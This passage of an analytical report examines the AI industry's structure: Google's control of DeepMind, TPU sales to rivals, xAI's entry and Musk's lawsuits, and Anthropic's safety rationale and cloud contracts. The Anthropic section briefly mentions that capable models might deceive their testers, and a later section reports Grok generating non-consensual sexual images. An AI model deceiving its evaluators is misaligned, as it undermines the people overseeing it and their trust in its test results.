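The founders then spent years asking for stronger protection, in the form of an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, quoting a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report. The options included a partial spin-off and a legal form that non-profit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Google called off the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. From then on, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review the laboratory's work.

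Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 book about DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, that Hassabis and another co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, tried to buy DeepMind back from Google. They recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to put up $1 billion, and three years of legal work followed, but Google would not give up the company. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis, so this account may be closer to the founders' version than to Google's. Google also had reason to refuse, since it had funded DeepMind for years and would have been setting up a competitor.

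Hoffman's offer of $1 billion matched Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. In the bargaining example above, an offer from a third party gets a developer better terms even if the developer turns it down. Hoffman's offer helped DeepMind much less, because only Google could agree to sell the company. The founders could threaten to resign, but they would have had to leave DeepMind's code and computers behind.

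After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*). According to Google DeepMind, Brain had worked on image generation, speech and robotics. Both laboratories had been developing language models. Hassabis became head of the combined unit. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), he moved researchers onto shared code and gave them defined goals, a method he knew from making video games. Within two and a half years, Google's Gemini models outranked OpenAI's on benchmarks.

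The merger gave Hassabis many more researchers, but it also made his laboratory responsible for one of Google's most important products. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive and became the unit's chairman. Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

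According to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind engineers said the change took away some of the laboratory's remaining independence. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy. But that autonomy depends on Google continuing to allow it.

### What ownership changes

Google owns DeepMind, so Google decides when the two disagree. Microsoft and OpenAI had to negotiate when they reached a question their contract had not settled, such as what counts as an API product, and no contract can cover every question that will come up over ten years. Economists call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual control", and it is much of what a buyer gets by acquiring a company instead of signing a deal with it.

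Google's ownership of DeepMind avoids several of the problems that Microsoft and OpenAI had. Google and DeepMind have no reason to argue about exclusivity, because DeepMind cannot take its models to Amazon unless Google agrees. A revenue share between them would only move money from one part of Alphabet to another.

Common ownership also removes most of the risk of hold-up. In the earlier example, Microsoft would not build the supercomputer because OpenAI would get half of the extra gain. A single owner would keep the whole gain, so it would build the machine. Google has designed its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), since the mid-2010s, and it could design chips and models to suit each other without worrying that DeepMind would later move to another supplier.

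DeepMind paid for this by losing the powers that OpenAI gradually won back:

| Year | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Belongs to Google, which covers its losses; its managers are seeking autonomy | Takes $1 billion from Microsoft and agrees to rent only from Azure |
| 2021 | Google ends the autonomy talks | Takes another $2 billion; a non-profit board stays in control |
| 2023 | Google merges it with Google Brain | Takes $10 billion more; its board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns after staff threaten to leave |
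| 2026 | Its head reports directly to Google's chief executive | Can rent from, and sell through, any cloud provider |

OpenAI and DeepMind were most alike in 2019, when each depended on one large company for nearly all its computers. DeepMind may have been more comfortable, since it did not have to raise money. Around that time Hassabis turned down OpenAI's offer to create a joint venture in advanced AI, according to four people familiar with the offer cited by bdnews24 (2025). But OpenAI depended on Microsoft through a contract, which it could renegotiate as its position improved, whereas Google owned DeepMind and could reorganise it at any time. By 2023 Microsoft could influence who ran OpenAI only by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff.

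DeepMind also lost the power to refuse uses of its models. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after staff protested against a military contract, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, Nolan reported. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal after trying for months to change the company's course. Staff in London started a union drive, but Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily.

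An independent developer may also agree to a Pentagon deal. OpenAI could have turned the Pentagon down but signed a similar deal, while Anthropic kept its restrictions. DeepMind's leaders could at most have tried to persuade Google to do as Anthropic did.

DeepMind's researchers can still leave, which gives them some of the bargaining power that the laboratory lacks. In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. Google has paid some staff large bonuses to stay. Chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues left in August to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google will be an investor and cloud provider, as Microsoft is to OpenAI.

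### Selling chips and computers to rivals

Google began renting out TPUs through its cloud business in 2018, but for years they mostly ran Google's own work, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. In 2025 Google began a broad effort to sell TPUs to others. It guaranteed billions of dollars of leases and debt so that Fluidstack, a small data centre company, could supply TPUs to Anthropic, The Information reported. By October 2026 Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers and was also placing the chips in customers' own data centres (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

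Three of DeepMind's four largest American rivals now use these chips or plan to. Anthropic's commitments are by far the largest disclosed. In Anthropic's prospectus, Parekh found $161.2 billion of TPU leases through Broadcom and another $114.5 billion for Google Cloud, some of which may not be for TPUs. Anthropic estimates that it could spend a further $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. That would bring the total to roughly $400 billion, about half of the computing it expects to buy.

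Meta runs TPUs in its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. OpenAI plans to buy them too, according to The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reported that OpenAI wants to add computing power quickly. Parekh also noted an OpenAI job advertisement for an engineer to lead the adaptation of its models to TPUs, which suggests that OpenAI means to use them for more than a trial.

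Equipping competitors is lucrative for Google. Google Cloud's revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, double that of a year earlier, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, more than a quarter of Alphabet's total. Larger volumes also spread the cost of designing each chip, and Google presumably learns something about its hardware from demanding customers like Anthropic. According to SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, explained the sales to Anthropic as the natural consequence of being a "platform company".

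Google has to weigh the income from renting chips to a rival against the business Gemini loses when that rival's models improve. How much Google's chips add to that loss depends on how much capacity the rival could get elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that renting out a batch of chips earns Google 10, and that the models a rival builds on them cost Gemini 15. If the rival has no other source of chips, Google should refuse. But if the rival could find four fifths of the capacity elsewhere, Gemini would lose 12 even if Google refused, so refusing would save Google only 3 while giving up 10 in rental income.

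Google also gets back part of what Anthropic gains, because it owned roughly 14 percent of the company before the listing, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic uses Amazon's and Nvidia's chips as well as Google's, and it called Amazon its primary training partner in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*.

The calculation gets harder when chips are scarce everywhere, as they were in 2026. The rival can then replace less of what Google withholds, and Google could use the same chips for its own research. In July Google reported $514 billion of unfilled cloud orders, and Pichai (2026) described the company as "supply constrained" in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google also limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded its capacity, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*. The shortage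 seems to have been real, but a customer would have trouble telling it apart from an attempt to hold back a competitor, so rivals have good reason to keep a second supplier.

Google's researchers are also short of computing power. Advisor Perspectives (2026) described one who left because he did not expect to get enough for a project on how AI understands images. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* linked such departures to Google selling Anthropic the same chips its researchers need. In August, SemiAnalysis thought Kurian had probably gained more control over how Google allocates its computing power. But in October, Pichai said DeepMind's frontier research gets priority, even when that limits cloud sales in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

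These accounts may all be true. Current and former employees told Advisor Perspectives that computing power went mostly to high-priority projects such as improving Gemini, so researchers with other ideas could still run short even if DeepMind had priority. Ownership has moved the conflict over resources between developer and cloud provider inside the company. When DeepMind needs more computing power, it has to make its case to Pichai, whereas OpenAI can sign with another supplier.

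### Can DeepMind afford to be more careful?

A developer inside a rich company could in principle take more time over safety, because it does not depend on its next model for income. Alphabet's search and related advertising brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is nearly four times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do well without being at the frontier.

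DeepMind's early history gives the argument some support. Insiders told bdnews24 that Hassabis worked against some efforts that might have brought Alphabet revenue or a better position in the AI race, and that he pursued a Nobel Prize as one of DeepMind's business objectives. Few companies that depended on selling AI could have done that. However, a laboratory that can wait for revenue may spend its time on science rather than safety.

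Google was also slow to release a chatbot. It presented a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public when ChatGPT appeared. Caution was probably part of the reason, since a chatbot that made things up could damage Google's reputation. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could take traffic from search pages with advertisements. As long as no competitor offered such a chatbot, Google had little to gain by replacing its own product.

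ChatGPT reversed that incentive. If people were going to ask a chatbot anyway, Google wanted them to ask its own. Its search income might have let it wait, but also gave it a lot to lose. A tenth of Alphabet's search revenue is now about $25 billion a year. Within five months of ChatGPT's release, Google had declared a code red, launched its chatbot Bard and merged its two AI laboratories to move faster.

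Google does not seem to have gone back to being unusually careful. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager". When Hassabis stepped back in August 2026, Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work", and Kavukcuoglu promised "absolute intention and velocity". One engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time because of the race.

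Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed Google's failure to prioritise coding ability, and Axios' sources also mentioned low morale. None of them described Google as holding the model back for safety, so the delay does not seem to be a counterexample, although Google could withstand it better than a start-up could.

Alphabet's other income also protects it less than it once did. The company spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, more than its $40.6 billion of operating income, and its shares fell nearly 12 percent the day after it reported the results. Shareholders already uneasy about this spending may not welcome a decision to delay the products it is meant to pay for. Dean told the New York Times that his new company, Discovery Loop, might sometimes put other goals ahead of its own financial interests. He had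 a reason to promote the company, but his 27 years at Google also put him in a good position to compare it with Google.

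## xAI and the argument for a third major developer

In April 2023, with OpenAI allied to Microsoft and DeepMind inside Google, Elon Musk said, "I think I will create a third option." He admitted that he would be "starting very late in the game", according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Third Horse’ in Google-Microsoft AI Race*. On 23 May he told a Wall Street Journal event in London that there should be "a significant third horse in the race". He thought the alliance between Microsoft and OpenAI worked very well, and suggested that X.AI, a company he had just set up, might form a similar one with Twitter and Tesla, which he also ran, according to Axios' *Elon Musk teases new AI project*.

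Musk also had a safety reason for wanting to build "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth above all else. He thought an AI trying to understand the universe would probably not wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it.

Musk had argued for a counterweight before. Time (2026) reported that he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 because he worried that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it. In a 2016 email, he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to keep AI's power "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". The email appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from his later lawsuit against OpenAI. By 2023 he believed that Microsoft effectively controlled OpenAI, so in his view the counterweight to Google had become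 part of the problem.

### The argument in five premises

Musk never set out a formal argument, but his remarks suggest one with five premises:

1. Two alliances dominate frontier AI.
2. Two developers are too few to check each other.
3. A third developer would hold different values.
4. A third developer can find the money and catch up.
5. Its entry would not make the race more dangerous.

The argument for a third major developer depends on all five premises. Even if two developers are too few, that doesn't justify building a third if nobody can afford it or if it would make everyone less careful.

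In 2023 the two alliances did dominate financially, because Anthropic was still small. But Musk's description left out Meta and the Chinese developers, and the alliances' lead did not last. If other challengers were going to appear anyway, xAI was less needed. Musk could reply that nobody in 2023 could count on Anthropic's growth, so waiting for the two alliances to lose their lead would also have been risky.

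Whether two developers can check each other depends on the kind of check. Two can be enough for customers, since ChatGPT alone pushed Google into releasing a chatbot. Two developers would also find it easier to agree on safety rules, because each has only one other to watch. Three developers form three pairs that have to trust each other, and five form ten. However, having only two would also make it easier for them to agree to keep prices high or stay quiet about a shared problem. A third company could break such an agreement, and it gives staff and customers an alternative if they object to both of the others.

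Musk's reason for expecting a safer AI is weak. An AI might find people interesting and still treat them badly, as a biologist fascinated by mice may experiment on them. Developers also cannot yet reliably give a model the goals they intend. In 2016 Musk complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and others could make the same complaint about a company he controls. But the case for a third developer does not require its values to be better. If people with similar views build all the leading models, they may share blind spots that an outsider who makes different mistakes would notice.

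Musk thought a competitor needed talented people, a lot of expensive computing power and access to data. The leaders can pay for these partly from revenue, while a newcomer has to raise the money from investors as the leaders keep improving. But a newcomer knows which methods have worked, can hire people who developed them, and can buy newer chips than its rivals started with.

The premise about danger attracted criticism as soon as xAI launched. In March 2023, Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director who had co-founded the rival start-up Inflection AI, objected to "signing a six month pause while you're trying to accelerate your own effort" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Musk could answer that the letter asked everyone to stop,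 and that one company staying out achieves little if the others carry on. That is a fair point, but every developer can make the same argument, and no one will stop if they all rely on it.

Whether a third developer raises or lowers the risk also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 20 percent chance of building a seriously flawed model. If one sound model is enough to expose or counter the flawed ones, harm occurs only when every model is flawed, so a third developer cuts the risk from 4 percent to 0.8 percent. But if a single flawed model is enough to cause the harm, a third developer raises the risk from 36 percent to about 49 percent.

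One sound model is more likely to help when others give a slanted account of a political dispute, because users can compare answers. With biological weapons, a single model that would help someone make one may be enough to cause harm. The calculation leaves out how a new rival changes the care that other developers take, and formal models of AI races differ on this effect depending on their assumptions.

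### What xAI's history says about the premises

Musk and the head of his family office incorporated X.AI in Nevada in March 2023, the same month he signed the pause letter. He launched the company as xAI on 12 July, before the six-month pause he had called for would have ended. The Financial Times had reported in April that he had bought thousands of Nvidia processors for the project.

The founding team consisted of twelve men, including Musk. Most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind, which were among the companies xAI was supposed to differ from. xAI also took advice from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of existential risks from AI. Kyle Kosic, who had come from OpenAI, said that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities" (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

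By early 2025 xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from investors in OpenAI. In 2024 it built a large data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and it says the first 100,000 Nvidia chips were running there within 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that by December 2025, less than three years after xAI was founded, it was using a little over a third as much compute as OpenAI.

xAI's effect on concentration was fairly small. If the concentration index for compute is calculated without it, the other four developers score about 2,620. Including it brings the score down to about 2,220. The drop of 400 points is about a quarter of what the same formula gives for going from two equal firms to three. By the time xAI had become large, Anthropic and Meta were larger, so it joined the field as a fifth developer.

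The merger with SpaceX in February 2026 gave xAI access to much more capital and to Musk's plans for data centres in space, according to Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026). Investors in the combined company would mainly be buying a space business with an AI business attached. Like DeepMind, xAI became part of a much larger company with other sources of income. The merger supports the premise that a third developer can find money, but only for one whose founder already controls a company like SpaceX. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is better evidence that a start-up can find money without such an owner.

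Musk has also tried to buy a competitor. In February 2025 his lawyer offered OpenAI's board about $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets, on behalf of a group of buyers. If the board had accepted, Musk would have run xAI while his group owned the best-known developer in the field. The offer is hard to reconcile with a worry that there were too few independent developers, though Musk might say that he wanted to return OpenAI to its original mission.

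SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, in 2026 and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). The purchase let SpaceX offer Grok to Cursor customers who were already paying for AI coding help. Most AI developers would have to win those customers with a better model or reach them through another company's product.

Musk does not think that xAI, now SpaceXAI, has caught up. On 10 November 2026 he said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). This is good evidence, because he had no commercial reason to say it if it was untrue. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. That is less reliable, since he has an interest in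 promoting Grok and Anthropic will keep improving its own models. After more than three years and tens of billions of dollars, SpaceXAI is close enough to the leaders to compete with them but has not shown that it can keep up with them.

xAI's values did prove different in some ways, though it is hard to see how they made AI safer. In early 2026 several US states and foreign governments were investigating Grok for generating sexual images of people without their consent, including images of children. Grok models have also done badly in some outside safety tests, as have some of their competitors. Users who thought that other chatbots refused too much did get an alternative.

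xAI's entry did not start the race, because Google was already hurrying to answer ChatGPT when xAI launched. Whether xAI made the race faster is harder to say. It bid for the same chips and researchers as everyone else, and it showed that a newcomer could build a large data centre in months, which may have made other developers feel less secure in their lead. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had strong reasons to hurry without it.

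### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the original Memphis site, with more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The published terms come from each company's own prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two:

| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
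|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Total | About $44 billion to $46 billion at the full rate | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The June agreements already covered about 325,000 chips at Colossus and a second site, Colossus II, so SpaceX was charging roughly $3,850 per chip each month. The companies then amended the deal several times. Forlini also gives the October total as $120.5 billion, but that figure assumes neither side ends the deal early, so Anthropic may pay much less.

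SpaceX now depends heavily on this income. In the third quarter of 2026, a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5 percent of its revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX made its first profit as a public company that quarter, which Parekh credits to its AI business. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay about $37 billion a year, more than two fifths of the $88 billion maximum that SpaceX planned to invest in 2026.

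SpaceX could have used these machines to train Grok but rented them out, presumably because it expected more from the rent than from extra training, or because SpaceXAI could not yet make good use of so many chips. Anthropic's payments help fund the data centres where SpaceXAI trains its models, and Anthropic uses SpaceX's chips to build models that compete with Grok. SpaceX therefore has less to gain from taking Anthropic's customers than a competitor without these ties would.

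The 90-day notice period exposes both companies to hold-up, since either can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. Musk said in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". In June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it did not depend substantially on the contract, because it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. While chips are scarce, that claim is plausible and SpaceX has the stronger position. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either side could end the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, before much of Anthropic's planned replacement capacity arrives. If chips were in surplus, Anthropic could threaten to leave instead, and SpaceX would have to find another tenant for a very large number of machines.

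Anthropic warns in its prospectus that suppliers who also compete with it could put their own computing needs first, and could learn things about its business that help them compete. Forlini reports this warning about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it applies at least as well to SpaceX. If Grok 5 turned out well, SpaceXAI would want more computing power to serve it just when Anthropic was trying to respond. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across several kinds of chips and cloud providers, which gives it some protection.

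The lease also reverses some of xAI's effect on concentration. If each of the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 counts as one H100-equivalent, moving them from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's raises the index for the five developers from about 2,220 to 2,310. This increase cancels nearly a quarter of the reduction from xAI's presence. The true effect is probably larger, because the current lease covers more than Colossus 1.

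In another way, the lease serves Musk's original purpose. He wanted a counterweight to OpenAI and Google, and he has strengthened one by supplying Anthropic. But this required xAI to build data centres, which a company without its own AI models could also have done.

### The competition claims in court

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024. In November he expanded the case to 26 claims, adding xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant. Much of the case concerned OpenAI's shift from charity to business, but Musk and xAI also brought competition claims. They alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told OpenAI's investors to "fund no competitors", which would amount to a group boycott, an agreement to cut a rival off from something it needs. They also alleged that the two companies had shared board members, which US law forbids between competitors.

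Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. OpenAI argued that their departures settled the matter, according to The Star's *US supports Musk argument in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025).

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, the two US antitrust agencies, partly supported Musk's legal reasoning. They told the court that a resignation alone does not end a claim about shared directors, according to Gizmodo. They also argued that a boycott can be illegal even when the companies agreeing to it are at different levels of the supply chain, such as a developer and its investors (Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*). They took no position on many of Musk's other allegations.

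In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to order an immediate stop to any of this conduct. She dismissed the claim about shared directors because both people had left before Musk and xAI filed it. A defendant cannot escape a case by stopping the conduct, but that rule applies only if the plaintiff had a valid case when filing. She could therefore dismiss the claim without contradicting the agencies' statements about resignations.

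The judge found almost no usable evidence of the alleged boycott. xAI relied on newspaper articles and could not produce a sworn statement from any investor. Sam Altman swore that during the October 2024 funding round he had not told any investor that it had to stay out of OpenAI's competitors to take part, and that to his knowledge nobody else at OpenAI had either. He said that some investors had access to OpenAI's confidential information and would lose that access if they took an active stake in a competitor. This rule could still have discouraged some of them from backing xAI, and xAI's finance chief said that one investor had refused for this reason. But the judge could see legitimate reasons for protecting the information.

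xAI's success also counted against it. The judge noted that it had raised more than $11 billion, which made it hard to argue that OpenAI had shut it out of the capital market. The more easily a third developer can find money, the harder it is for that developer to show that the first two are blocking its way.

The judge put the competition claims aside and offered an early trial on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. By the trial in spring 2026, the jury had two claims left to consider, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, while the judge's 2025 order puts his donations at more than $44 million. The defendants said he was really suing to help xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches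 to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach its duties, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Microsoft. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported. He is right that the jury never decided whether OpenAI had wronged him. But he may find it hard to win on appeal, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026).

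The verdict did not settle the remaining competition claims. In July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider them (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). His prospects look poor. After three weeks of testimony, Gonzalez Rogers said that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). xAI is an awkward plaintiff because it competes in that industry itself.

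In August 2025, X Corp. and xAI filed a separate antitrust case in Texas against Apple and OpenAI over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices. A judge refused to dismiss it that November (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition*, 2025). SpaceXAI has since settled with Apple on confidential terms, but the case against OpenAI continues (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The case concerns access to users, which may be a more promising complaint for a developer that has had little trouble raising money.

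ChatGPT users have also challenged the Microsoft alliance, arguing that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. By then, OpenAI had been free for almost a year to buy computing power from anyone.

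## Anthropic: a rival founded on safety grounds, with several cloud partners

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, two years before Musk called for a third major developer to counterbalance two existing alliances. They expected other companies to build powerful AI whether or not they did, and thought it would go better if one of the leading developers took the dangers seriously and influenced the others. To remain a leading developer, Anthropic has needed enormous amounts of computing power, and it has bought much of it from companies that both own shares in Anthropic and compete with it.

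### The founders' argument

Anthropic argued in a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that safety research needs frontier models. Some dangerous behaviour, such as a model deceiving its testers, may appear only in very capable models. Some safety methods, such as having one model criticise another's answers, work only with strong models. A method that works on today's models may also fail on larger ones, and researchers can find out only by trying it on them. Anthropic acknowledged that working at the frontier could also speed up the development of the technology it was worried about.

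It is debatable how much of this research needs a company that competes at the frontier. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a university with enough chips can now study models nearly as capable as Anthropic's. But it can't observe how most of them were trained or how millions of customers use them. The argument for needing a frontier company was stronger in 2021, when outsiders had nothing comparable to download.

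The founders also hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's safeguards, a process that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, though they might have done so anyway. The strategy works only if Anthropic succeeds commercially, because Google would feel little competitive pressure from a small laboratory with mediocre models, however good its safeguards were.

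Commercial success also gives Anthropic a voice in policy. When a developer tells legislators it can afford to follow a safety rule, its competitors have a harder time arguing that they can't. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. But Anthropic also has a business to protect, and a company that already publishes a framework can accept such a law much more easily than a limit on how fast it may develop new models.

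### The objection that it adds a racer

Critics say Anthropic has simply added a strong competitor to a race it calls dangerous. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the developer "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

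The number of signatures is weak evidence. Some signers are safety researchers and others are accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to share the same complaint. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

The charge about self-improving AI is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's own filings support much of it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A week later Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

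Anthropic's main reply to this criticism is that stopping alone would achieve little. According to Mowshowitz, it is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A careful developer that stopped would also lose its reasons for being at the frontier, which were to do research, set an example and gain influence. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a unilateral pause, but it does not show that Anthropic was right to enter the race. It would also justify continuing in almost any circumstances as long as one competitor did the same.

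Whether Anthropic has done more good than harm depends on what would have happened without it. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, and Amazon and Google would have rented many of Anthropic's chips to someone else. When chips are scarce, a new developer mostly takes them from others, so Anthropic has added less compute to the race than it uses. Over several years, though, its orders lead suppliers to make more chips.

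Anthropic also seems to have put pressure on competitors in coding, its strongest area. Nolan attributes much of its recent growth to its coding tool, Claude Code, and Google's engineers blamed Gemini's troubles in 2026 partly on having neglected coding. Anthropic was more restrained at first, when having few customers and small bills made restraint easier. It said in the 2023 essay that it had trained a first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT, and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

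### Investors, suppliers and competitors

Anthropic's two largest corporate investors also supply its computing power. After the November listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion, roughly six times what the two had paid. Amazon also holds loans to Anthropic that it could convert into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 percent, but its contract limits how much of Anthropic it may own. Amazon can waive that limit but has so far chosen not to.

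Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and Microsoft was among the others. The banks used their option to buy extra shares, which raised the public offering to about $93.5 billion, based on the share count in Anthropic's closing notice (2026). A small part of that went to selling shareholders.

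Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describe the terms of the supply contracts:

| Partner | Investment | Minimum that Anthropic must spend | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.4 percent, without votes | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
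| Amazon | 14.6 percent, without votes, plus unconverted loans | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | Committed $5 billion in 2025 and bought more at the listing | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Nvidia | Committed $10 billion in 2025 and bought $10 billion more at the listing | Sells chips to Anthropic's suppliers | Not applicable |

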